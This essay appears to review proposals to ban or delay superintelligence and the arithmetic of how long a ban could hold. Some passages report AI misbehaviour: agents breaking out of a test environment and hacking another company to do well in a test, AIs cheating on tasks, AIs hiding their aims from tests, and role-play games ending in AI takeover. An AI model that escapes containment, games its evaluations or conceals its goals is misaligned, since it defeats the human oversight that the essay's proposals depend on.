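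But the treaty's articles include none of the four conditions. Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration". The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that conditions could change, but no article lists the changes that would matter. Article I prohibits superintelligence "by any means", and Article II defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A perfectly obedient system could still have that ability, so proving it safe would not exempt it from the ban.

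The Executive Council would have to amend the treaty by consensus to permit superintelligence. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in force indefinitely by refusing to agree, even if the other thought researchers had solved every problem on the list. The two could also agree to end the ban the day after it began, before researchers had solved any of the problems. A review conference would meet every three years under Article XIV, but the treaty would stay in force even if the conference achieved nothing.

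The compute limits would be easier to change, because the technical body could raise them unless a Council member vetoed the decision. If both governments paid little attention, the general prohibition would stay in force while the limits that made it effective gradually loosened.

The treaty looks much like a permanent ban with an amendment procedure if it is read without the accompanying report. There is a reasonable case for writing it that way, because nobody in 2025 could describe the right safety test for a technology that didn't exist, and a badly written condition might have forced governments to lift the ban too early. But officials reading the treaty thirty years later would find little in it to help them decide whether it had served its purpose. Negotiators could put the four conditions in an annex, or set a deadline for a new body to propose better ones.

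Leaving the treaty would not free a country from the ban. A government could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but during those months it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build a superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. A government powerful enough to ignore the treaty might also refuse to surrender its chips.

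### Why they would not settle for a few years

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want a longer one because alignment may be very hard, and because governments would probably need years to deal with unemployment and concentrated power anyway. Their proposed agreement would allow a halt of decades, which leaders could shorten if they concluded that less time was enough.

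The strongest practical reason for leaving the date open is that governments can end a ban early, but extending an expired one is no use if somebody has already built a superintelligence. This advantage is limited because both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to end the ban early under this treaty, so an overlong ban could be hard to shorten for purely political reasons.

Scher and colleagues also doubt that the ban could always last as long as necessary. A country outside the agreement might build a superintelligence, or a member might do so in secret. They think leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves. The ban could then end because it was failing, with none of its safety conditions met.

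### Buying time for smarter people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a ban on advanced AI development but reject permanent monitoring. They answer "No" in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, because they expect that researchers will eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or that some rogue group will get round the ban. They guess that stopping progress forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They would oppose a permanent stop even without such control, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

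Yudkowsky and Soares propose using the time a ban would provide to make people more intelligent. They think the first serious mistake with a superintelligence could kill everyone, so its builders could not rely on trial and error, as scientists usually do, and would have to succeed on the first attempt. They doubt that today's researchers are good enough to do this. They hope biotechnology will produce researchers who would never predict that an engineering project will finish on time and under budget unless it really will.

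Many AI companies plan instead to have AI systems do the alignment research. If that worked, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may not be able to solve the problem and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy. Enhanced humans would avoid the second difficulty, or at least replace it with the familiar one of deciding which people to trust, but they would take much longer to arrive.

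### How long enhancement would take

Yudkowsky and Soares speak of holding off superintelligence for "multiple decades" but give no timetable. Parents using IVF can already choose among embryos by genetic score, but Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic prediction would increase the gain. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), put the possible gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at about 11.5 points under much more favourable assumptions. That would be a large gain for a population, but it would not create the kind of researcher that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

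Larger gains would probably need extensive gene editing, or repeated selection among lab-grown embryos over several generations. Neither is ready for use in people. Suppose scientists took ten years to make one of them safe. The first children would need about 25 more years to grow up and train as researchers, and perhaps another ten to solve alignment. A ban that began in 2027 would have to last until about 2072. The ten-year figures are guesses, but no advance in genetics would remove the 25 years of childhood and education.

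Enhancing adults would avoid that wait. In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman proposed making many small genetic changes in the brain cells of living people. Nobody has shown that this would work. Delivering the edits safely to enough cells is difficult, and genes that affect intelligence while the brain is developing may do little in an adult.

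The proposal also assumes that more intelligent people would have much better judgement. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Stanovich, West and Toplak, in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), reviewed research on people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe, and found that it had very little to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these studies tested ordinary people, and that far greater intelligence might improve judgement. That is possible, but it extrapolates beyond anyone ever tested. Selecting people with a proven record of accurate forecasts would address the weakness more directly, and could start now.

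Enhancement could also make the ban harder to keep. Some of the new researchers might want to build superintelligence at once, and they would be unusually good at finding ways to do it with few resources. The plan works best if the cautious researchers build it first, or if the ban's inspectors are enhanced as well.

### Enhancement as a safety milestone

Enhancing researchers' intelligence is a way to reach a safety milestone, but it would not show that any AI system was safe. The enhanced researchers would still have to find an alignment method and give good reasons to trust it. A government that lifted the ban merely because such researchers existed would be lifting it before the milestone was reached.

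In practice the two could become hard to separate. If no one else could follow the researchers' arguments, the exit condition would amount to legislators trusting a small group of experts, which is less demanding than the broad scientific consensus in the Statement on Superintelligence. The experts could earn some of that trust by predicting the results of experiments on weaker systems, year after year, before anyone relied on their judgment about the dangerous one. That record would also count towards the first of the treaty's conditions.

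### A Narrow Path and PauseAI

Other campaigners propose different endings. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), by its founder Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, calls for governments to begin with laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would then create an international system able to survive rivalry between states, and researchers would develop a science of intelligence so that people could build transformative AI and keep it under control.

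The 20 years are a planning target, and the restrictions would not lapse after that time. The plan is also less clearly aimed at superintelligence than MIRI's, since AI can transform an economy without being better than humans at essentially everything. A government could complete the programme and still keep the ban. This is consistent with the British bill ControlAI later drafted, which has no exit condition.

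PauseAI, a protest movement that Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its original proposal covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would stop training long before superintelligence. An international agency could approve a system above that limit if the developer could guarantee that it was safe. As with Aguirre's licences, the pause could end for one system and continue for the rest.

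The Future of Life Institute lists both groups as endorsers of its Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles from March 2026. But PauseAI demands democratic control over a superintelligence once it exists, which is different from the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence requires before anyone builds one. Voters might welcome a safe superintelligence that obeyed only the company that owned it, which could satisfy the statement but would not satisfy PauseAI.

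## The case for a short delay and against open-ended bans

Some people fear superintelligence as much as campaigners for a ban do, but think any agreement to stop it would fall apart within a few decades. They would rather slow AI down for about ten years and use the time to make it safe. Others are less afraid of AI than of what governments would have to do to hold it back indefinitely.

### Plan A

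The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It became famous for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or in permanent rule by a very small group. In July 2026 it published "Plan A", a scenario about what governments should do instead. The group's announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

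Under Plan A, the two governments mainly restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. Kokotajlo fears an "intelligence explosion", or very fast recursive self-improvement. He said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that AI would keep improving under the plan at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades. His co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

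| Time in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two governments make a deal and halt AI development for about six months while they set up monitoring |
| Early 2030s | They raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, at the same rate and at the same time |
| Mid-2030s | AI matches top human experts in almost every profession, and they hold it at that level |
| Later 2030s | Huge numbers of these expert-level AIs work on alignment |
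| Around 2040 | The governments judge alignment solved and allow superintelligence |

Even during this slowdown, expert-level AIs would do most work more cheaply than people, and the economy would double in size about once a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and the rest would live on a government dividend.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how each government could check on the other. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. They would find about 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of data centres. Each government would move these chips into monitored data centres open to the other's auditors. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, but this is his own account, not the group's official one.

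Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, although customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo wants outside scientists to be able to spot dangerous methods or hidden loyalties. Publication would also let other companies and countries catch up, so that no single company or president controlled all the best AI. Each government would regulate its own companies, and other governments would watch and complain, but no world regulator would oversee them.

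Plan A gives a 5% to 20% chance that governments will do something like it. Kokotajlo thinks that even if they did, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Many critics object that superintelligence isn't close enough to justify these measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls that the loudest objection and in some ways the best one. If the critics are right, a speed limit on AI development would itself do little damage, because nobody would be moving fast enough to exceed it. But companies would still have to give away their trade secrets, and governments would still have to negotiate and staff a very intrusive inspection system.

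### What the ten years are for

Kokotajlo expects alignment to take much longer than a few months, partly because tests could miss an AI that was hiding its aims. Developers might also have to abandon a design and start again several times. He doubts that human researchers by themselves could finish in a decade.

Plan A therefore relies on AIs to do the research, starting before anyone fully trusts them. Several AIs from different companies would monitor every working AI, while people and other AIs tried to defeat the monitoring. Researchers would then change the training methods, inspect the models' internal workings and repeat the process until they had expert-level AIs that were honest in every situation they could test. Vast numbers of those AIs would look for methods that also work on a superintelligence, perhaps including new kinds of AI whose behaviour people can prove things about.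 Kokotajlo thinks a billion such AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could plausibly succeed in a few years.

People would struggle to digest that much research, because they would have to decide which results to believe while still thinking at the usual speed. Kokotajlo says researchers at MIRI expect Plan A to fail even earlier, when officials approve AIs that only seem aligned. He largely agrees about the danger, and guesses that the plan would most likely fail because regulators wrongly approved a dangerous system, probably in the first few years.

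Regulators would have a simpler job under an open-ended ban, because they would only have to keep refusing permission. Plan A would require them to decide repeatedly how much capability is safe, while companies and rival governments pressed them to hurry.

### Whether the date or the conditions decide

Formally, the delay ends when certain conditions are met. Kokotajlo says that if researchers had not solved the relevant problems by 2040, governments "could have just kept delaying". Alexander describes two thresholds. Once people are very certain that the expert-level AIs are aligned, they give those AIs the final say over a few things such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy. Superintelligence has to wait for an alignment method that will provably work on AIs much more capable than these. In the scenario, both thresholds are met around 2040, but Alexander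 says the second could wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advised it.

Before the first threshold, however, there is something close to a deadline. Alexander thinks the deal itself might collapse if it dragged on for decades. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might also build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than ten years. And as chips and methods improve, a university's computers may eventually be enough to build one, and then inspectors could no longer find everyone. Any of these could happen before alignment researchers finish their work. Plan A is formally a conditional ban, but it sets its pace on the expectation that the ban won't last.

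There is also no single authority to decide whether the exit condition has been met. Kokotajlo described a case in which the United States decides that it can build superintelligence safely but other countries aren't convinced. They could destroy the American data centres if they were frightened enough, but they might hesitate if they thought things would probably be fine. The United States would then go ahead, so one overconfident government could end the delay for everybody.

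Kokotajlo has some sympathy for stopping the development of new AI, which his group calls "Plan S". He objects mostly that a new president might abandon the ban, and companies would then resume racing with little gained from the wait. Plan A would at least have produced better alignment research in each year before it collapsed. He says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that governments could keep stable deals for decades. His dispute with MIRI is therefore partly about diplomacy, and evidence about how long treaties last could change either side's mind.

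### The danger of a broken slowdown

Plan A restricts new training methods much more than it restricts data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) objects that this would make a breakdown far more dangerous. In the scenario, the world's computing power for AI grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

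- by 2033, two tenfold increases make it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster
- by 2040, four tenfold increases make it 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The factor of five is only an estimate, and because it is applied four times by 2040, small changes to it have a large effect. With a factor of three, the 2040 explosion would take four or five days, which is still very little time for a government to notice and respond.

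Plan A acknowledges this problem and proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new computing power. America might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. Chips could also stop working unless the rival kept sending them permission to run.

Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. If America cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but America would then destroy China's, and by that time most of both economies would depend on AI. Fear of retaliation is what makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it would discourage China from punishing the cheating.

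Forethought would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting training methods improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could permit more data centres later, but they would find it very hard to demolish ones that everyone had come to depend on. Neither side claims to be sure, and Kokotajlo calls Forethought's plan a very reasonable alternative. He replies that nobody can uninvent a training method, and that spare computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient designs.

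### Barnett's argument against an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett doesn't share the campaigners' fear of AI. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023), he was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but thought an indefinite one would probably be harmful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If governments demand proof that advanced AI is safe, nobody will supply it within six months, and perhaps not for decades or even centuries, because an AI might hide its intentions.
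2. Governments will therefore keep extending the pause, with support from people who like it for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs.
3. Meanwhile chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so more and more people can afford to build advanced AI.
4. A country that breaks the ban could become enormously rich, and governments can't even stop one another from running tax havens.
5. To keep the ban working, inspectors will have to watch ever smaller computers, and eventually what researchers tell each other.
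6. So the ban will end in something like a global police state, or it will fail.

Barnett thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. One of his examples was Germany's 2011 halt to nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months.

He used "advanced AI" to mean AI that could cheaply do nearly all intellectual work, which is less capable than superintelligence. This affects the fourth step, because if a ban covered only superintelligence, countries could already get rich from the AI it allowed and would have less to gain by cheating. Plan A has this advantage, since it holds AI at expert level for years. MIRI's treaty has much less of this advantage because it would stop large training runs altogether.

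The first step of Barnett's argument assumes that governments will demand strict proof. The Statement on Superintelligence requires only scientific consensus, which is a lower standard, since scientists agree on many things they can't prove. But consensus might also take decades, and a delay that long would be enough for the rest of his argument.

### How Barnett's forecasts look in 2026

Barnett was right that nobody would soon prove advanced AI safe. He also expected calls for restrictions to grow stronger as AI improved, and the American and British bills fit that prediction. No government has yet imposed the long pause he thought possible, so the claim that officials would keep extending one is still a guess.

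Barnett's forecast about cost is harder to judge. He suggested that developers would eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The FLOP figure comes from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does, and brains may be a poor guide to what training requires. The prohibition in MIRI's treaty begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, so if he is right, officials would have to keep lowering the limit, as he predicts in the fifth step of his argument.

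Barnett has done worst on the dangers of AI itself. In 2023 he thought the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with how real systems behaved. He pointed to GPT-4's good behavior and expected commercial pressure to make most advanced AIs more ethical than most people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to do well in the test. Kokotajlo noted that AIs had already done each part of this separately, by cheating on tasks and by hacking when told to. The incident supplies some of the evidence that Barnett said was missing, though it doesn't show that AIs would try to take over the world. He had also written that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, a global police state would be better.

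### How far the policing would have to go

Barnett's example of extreme enforcement comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if scientists discovered a way for almost anyone to cause mass destruction, such as a nuclear bomb made from household materials. Ordinary policing would not be enough, because even one failure in a million would be too many. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that they were not allowed to take off. Computers would analyse the recordings in real time, and officers would investigate anything suspicious.

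Bostrom was exploring what prevention might require and did not recommend the necklaces. His scenario would apply to AI only if people could build a dangerous system at home. As long as building one takes thousands of chips, governments can inspect data centres instead of homes.

So the amount of policing depends on whether progress continues during the ban, and a ban can slow progress. Barnett used two rates. The price of computation had halved every two to three years, and in one field, computer vision, improved methods had halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and both rates continue for ten years, with prices halving every two and a half:

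| What continues during the ban | Cost of the same result after ten years |
|---|---|
| Cheaper chips and better methods | About $600 |
| Better methods only | About $10,000 |
| Cheaper chips only | About $6 million |
| Neither | $100 million |

The $600 figure is only a rough illustration, since the nine-month figure was very uncertain even for computer vision. But the comparison shows that better methods are harder to control than chips. A government can inspect a few chip factories without disturbing ordinary citizens, while researchers can develop better methods on modest equipment and publish them. Barnett thought that stopping these researchers would require an unprecedented police force and limits on free speech.

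Limits on computing power would also slow the researchers somewhat, because many methods are useful only at a large scale and need large experiments to test. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one person estimated that about 90% of progress depends on scale. Someone else, who had worked on the scenario, guessed that heavy restrictions on computing power could buy 15 to 30 years "in many worlds" without a general halt to research. These are informed guesses, but if they are roughly right, governments could keep a ban in place for a generation without spying on everyone.

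They would get less help if they also tried to keep research secret. Another commenter wanted to make spreading new AI methods a serious crime. Kokotajlo was open to stronger measures but worried that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. And if secrecy meant that only the American and Chinese governments knew how to build a superintelligence cheaply, each could do so in secret, and no necklace would prevent it because the people in charge of the police would be the ones breaking the ban.

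### Whether a ban leads to dictatorship

Barnett's last step offers two endings for a pause, failure or a worldwide police state, and failure seems much more likely. A commenter on his essay replied that governments and voters would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that totalitarian governments have been common, and that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. But the existence of police states doesn't show that countries with elections would create a worldwide one to stop a technology that many of their citizens want.

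The researcher Jeffrey Heninger disputed the choice in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), pointing to industries in which bans or crushing regulation had stopped progress while the rest of society carried on much as before. He argued that ordinary laws might hold AI back in the same way, without a world government. His precedents show that stopping a technology needn't ruin a free country. However, few of them involved something that a small group could build in secret and that might then make that group more powerful than any government. Heninger's case is therefore much stronger for the early decades of a ban, when dangerous AI still needs a large and expensive data centre, than for a later period when it might not.

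In MIRI's reply, Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the current race creates more. Kokotajlo fears the race too, because it might leave one to three companies owning the only superintelligences, with their leaders choosing the machines' values in private. He thinks a complete shutdown might be even better than Plan A at preventing this. Forethought worries that Plan A would help China catch up in both chips and methods, which would give China a better chance of winning the race if the deal collapsed. Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator.

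The comparison with the race is convincing as long as superintelligence would otherwise be close and enforcing a ban requires inspecting only large data centres. It is less convincing for a ban in its fiftieth year, when enforcement might require much harsher measures, which might outlast the ban. Barnett pointed out that eastern Germans still voted differently from western Germans decades after reunification. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban but share his worry about a permanent one.

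### The loss from never building it

A ban could also halt progress permanently. Bostrom has long counted "permanent stagnation", alongside extinction, as a way humanity could lose its future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He thought a permanent freeze on technology would probably be one, even if a well-meaning government imposed it.

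Their reasoning starts from how long the future could be. If people or their descendants could live for millions of years and settle other star systems, then almost everything valuable is still to come. A civilisation that stopped developing would survive for a time but lose nearly all of that value. It would also remain exposed to pandemics, wars and asteroids, and Barnett thought one of these might eventually destroy it.

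A ban on superintelligence is much narrower than a freeze on all technology. People could still cure diseases and build spacecraft, only more slowly. The objection depends on whether humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of what it could achieve, and nobody knows. Someone who shares Torres's view of extinction might not see a loss, since on that view nobody is wronged by never having been born.

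The same reasoning also strongly supports long bans that eventually end. Barnett cites an older calculation by Bostrom, in which reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future is that valuable, very little would be lost by waiting fifty years. Barnett rejects the calculation because it treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that a civilisation delayed for a million years would be just as good. But anyone who accepts it has little reason to worry about a ban that lasts a century, though they should still worry about one that never ends.

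### How a pause can go wrong

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to build superintelligence from the point of view of people now alive, most of whom will be dead within a few decades if nothing changes. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, for example by becoming a permanent ban.

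A pause could also leave everyone hardly safer than before if little alignment research gets done during it. Kokotajlo's group has run about ten role-playing exercises that begin with America and China agreeing to something like Plan A. In one, the players cut the computing power available for AI development but did not make companies publish their research. Few people could work with advanced models, so alignment research had made little progress after a couple of years. A new administration then removed the limits, AI development sped up, and AIs with the wrong aims took over. Kokotajlo recalls this sort of thing happening roughly twice. The players were acting out what they found plausible, so the games illustrate how a pause could fail but are weak evidence about what real governments would do.

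That kind of sudden jump would get bigger the longer a pause lasted, and Barnett thinks fear of it could make the pause permanent. Officials might keep postponing the decision to lift it even after alignment research had gone well. Forethought's proposal to stop building data centres would reduce the problem, because less unused computing power would build up during the pause. Governments could also lift the restrictions in small steps, as Plan A does with its capability ceiling.

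A fixed expiry date would make a pause less likely to become permanent. But it would not ensure that researchers had finished their work by then, and a government that let the pause lapse on schedule could end up in the same position as the players.

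## How the risk of failure adds up over decades

A superintelligence ban has to hold every year, and a longer ban gives people more chances to break it. Suppose the chance of failure is the same each year, and call it p. The ban gets through one year with probability 1 − p, and through n years with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, which is roughly the delay in Plan A. It has a 64% chance of lasting 45 years, which is how long human enhancement might take on the rough timetable given earlier, and a 37% chance of lasting a century. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, the ban would need a yearly risk of failure of about 0.1%.

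Two people can therefore agree on how likely a ban is to fail each year and still disagree about whether to rely on it, because one of them needs it to last longer.

### Risks that rise or fall

The risk of a real ban failing would change as inspectors gained experience and technology improved. The hazard rate is that risk per year, given that the ban has held so far. Strictly, as *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) points out, it is a rate and not a probability, so it can be higher than 1. At a constant rate of 2 a year, a ban would last six months on average.

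Adding up the hazard rate over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance that the ban survives is then

survival = e^(−H)

The formula comes from dividing the period into very short intervals and multiplying the chances of surviving each one. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and means a failure chance of about 11%. The chance is slightly less than 12% because something that has already failed can't fail again.

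Consider three imaginary bans:

- The steady ban has a hazard of 1% a year for ever, so H = 0.01 × t after t years.
- The falling ban starts at 1% a year, and its hazard halves every ten years. H = 0.01 × (10 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/10)), which never exceeds 0.144.
- The rising ban starts at only 0.1% a year, but its hazard doubles every five years. H = 0.001 × (5 / ln 2) × (2^(t/5) − 1), which grows without limit.

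| Chance of having failed by | Steady | Falling | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 9.5% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Year 20 | 18.1% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Year 30 | 25.9% | 11.9% | 36.5% |
| Year 40 | 33.0% | 12.7% | 84.1% |
| Year 100 | 63.2% | 13.4% | Almost 100% |

The rising ban looks the best of the three for its first decade. By year 20 it is as likely to have failed as the falling ban, but its hazard is now 1.6% a year, compared with 0.25% for the falling ban. By year 40 the rising ban has very probably failed, while the falling ban is hardly more likely to have failed than it was at year 20.

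The ban whose risk keeps falling has about an 87% chance of lasting for ever. It is never perfectly safe, but its total future risk is only equal to that of about 14 years at the original 1%. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, calls this 14-year figure the "years at risk". Medical statisticians use a similar idea, the "cure fraction", which *Is there a cap on longevity? (2021)* defines as the chance that the event never happens. The cure fraction is above zero only if the cumulative hazard stays finite.

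So the hazard has to fall fast enough for its sum to stay finite, and falling towards zero isn't always enough. If the hazard were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit, and the ban would be certain to fail eventually. But this ban would take about a million years to become as likely to have failed as the falling ban. Governments planning for the next century or two should care more about the size of the sum over that period than about whether it is finite.

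Nobody knows which of these curves a superintelligence ban would follow. It might combine them, with the hazard starting high while inspectors were still finding the world's chips, then falling, then rising again as dangerous AI became cheaper to build. In Gan's model of an AI pause, for instance, growing computing power gradually makes the agreement harder to sustain.

### Existential security and the time of perils

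Toby Ord applies the same arithmetic to the survival of humanity. He calls a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low "existential security". In a passage from *The Precipice* collected in *What is existential security*, he supposes that people reduce the risk to 1% a century and keep it there. Humanity would then last another 100 centuries on average, which he thinks is far too short. If people cut the risk by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He recommends treating risk as a fixed budget for the whole future, of which each generation uses part.

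A permanent ban would have to meet this standard by itself. Its supporters need a reason to expect that the yearly risk of failure will keep falling, or at least start extremely low. A conditional ban can tolerate a higher yearly risk because it is meant to end.

People who want a conditional ban, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, assume that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for a period in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to avoid doing so. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought humanity was in one, and wrote in 2011 that if we act wisely for a few centuries we will survive our "most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill (2020) notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit's books assert this without arguing for it, and that if the risk instead stays high indefinitely, we should not expect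 humanity to have a very long future.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. In *High risk, low reward* he asks how much it is worth to reduce a 20% risk of extinction this century by a tenth. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% a century, the reduction is worth as much as 160 extra centuries of human life. If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, it is worth only about a tenth of one century, because something else will probably kill everyone anyway. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should make great efforts to survive the weekend, but the second has less reason to, because they are almost certain to die before the year ends.

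He then examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall:

- Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds them vague about how this would happen. Uniting the world's countries, for example, might make governments care perhaps twenty times as much about extinction, and he thinks the risk needs to fall much further than that.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology more than from consumption, and that governments often neglect dangers they share with other countries.
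- Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids. It would do much less against a hostile superintelligence, which could probably reach Mars too.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by helping a single authority manage every other risk. This is a large omission for the debate about superintelligence, because many people who want a conditional ban expect the technology to make humanity much safer once somebody can build it properly. His argument is still a problem for them, because the wait until then has to be short compared with how long the ban is likely to hold.

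Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if technology stops at a level where the yearly risk is above zero, catastrophe is certain in the end. They imagine the world going back to 1924. The risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would go wrong. In their basic model, faster progress makes long-term survival more likely whenever survival is possible, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage.

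A superintelligence ban would stop one technology while others continued, a case that Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their basic result doesn't cover. They also consider dangers that come from running an experiment rather than from living with its results. Running such an experiment sooner doesn't change the danger, but never running it avoids the danger. Training the first superintelligence seems more like this kind of experiment, at least if the main fear is that it escapes control as soon as it exists.

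### Temporary and lasting reductions

A government that wants a long ban should care about how long its precautions will keep working. The steady ban has a 37% chance of surviving a century. Extra inspectors would raise that to only 39% if they halved the hazard for the first ten years, but to 61% if they halved it for the whole century. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people who calculate the value of preventing extinction often mistake a reduction in one period's risk for a reduction in the total risk.

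In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that we should give some real weight to the possibility that humanity gets existential risk close to zero and keeps it there. This matters for bans because a ban's chance of surviving a very long period depends mostly on the best case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a ban would be practically unbreakable and a 90% chance that it would have a 1% chance of failing each year. The ban then has a nearly 11% chance of lasting 500 years, almost all of it from the possibility that it is unbreakable. Using the average annual risk of 0.9% instead would wrongly give about 1%.

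That is some comfort to supporters of a permanent ban, but on the same assumptions the ban would still have an 89% chance of failing.

### Where the yearly risk comes from

A single figure such as 1% a year is easier to judge when split into parts. For secret projects, a rough formula is

hazard = attempts per year × chance of escaping detection × chance of success

Suppose ten governments or companies are capable of trying, and each has a 2% chance of starting a secret project in any year. That makes 0.2 attempts a year, or one every five years. Suppose one project in ten stays hidden for long enough, and half of those manage to build a superintelligence:

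0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1% a year

Reducing the hazard to 0.1% would take large improvements at every stage. It would fall that far if, for example, there were half as many attempts, inspectors missed one in twenty instead of one in ten, and only a fifth of the hidden projects succeeded. These figures are invented, but they show how much a ban would need to achieve to have a good chance of lasting a century.

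Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, make a similar calculation for nuclear weapons. About ten advanced countries know how to produce the fuel for a bomb but haven't built one. Allison and Herzog give each a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, or about 0.05 attempts a year in total. As a check, they count four clear secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives about 0.06 a year. If inspectors caught 90% of attempts, about one would go undetected every 200 years. An undetected programme might still fail to produce a bomb, so this rate is not the same as the risk that a ban on nuclear weapons would fail.

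Would inspectors do as well with AI? *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder can probably be traced too, which would leave about a million untraced. A site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult to hide, but nobody can completely rule it out. At the chip speed used in earlier examples, such a site could reach the American bill's pause threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Inspectors would be much more likely to find the site while it was being built than to catch the training run.

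The chance of success is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody knows how much computing power or research a superintelligence would take.

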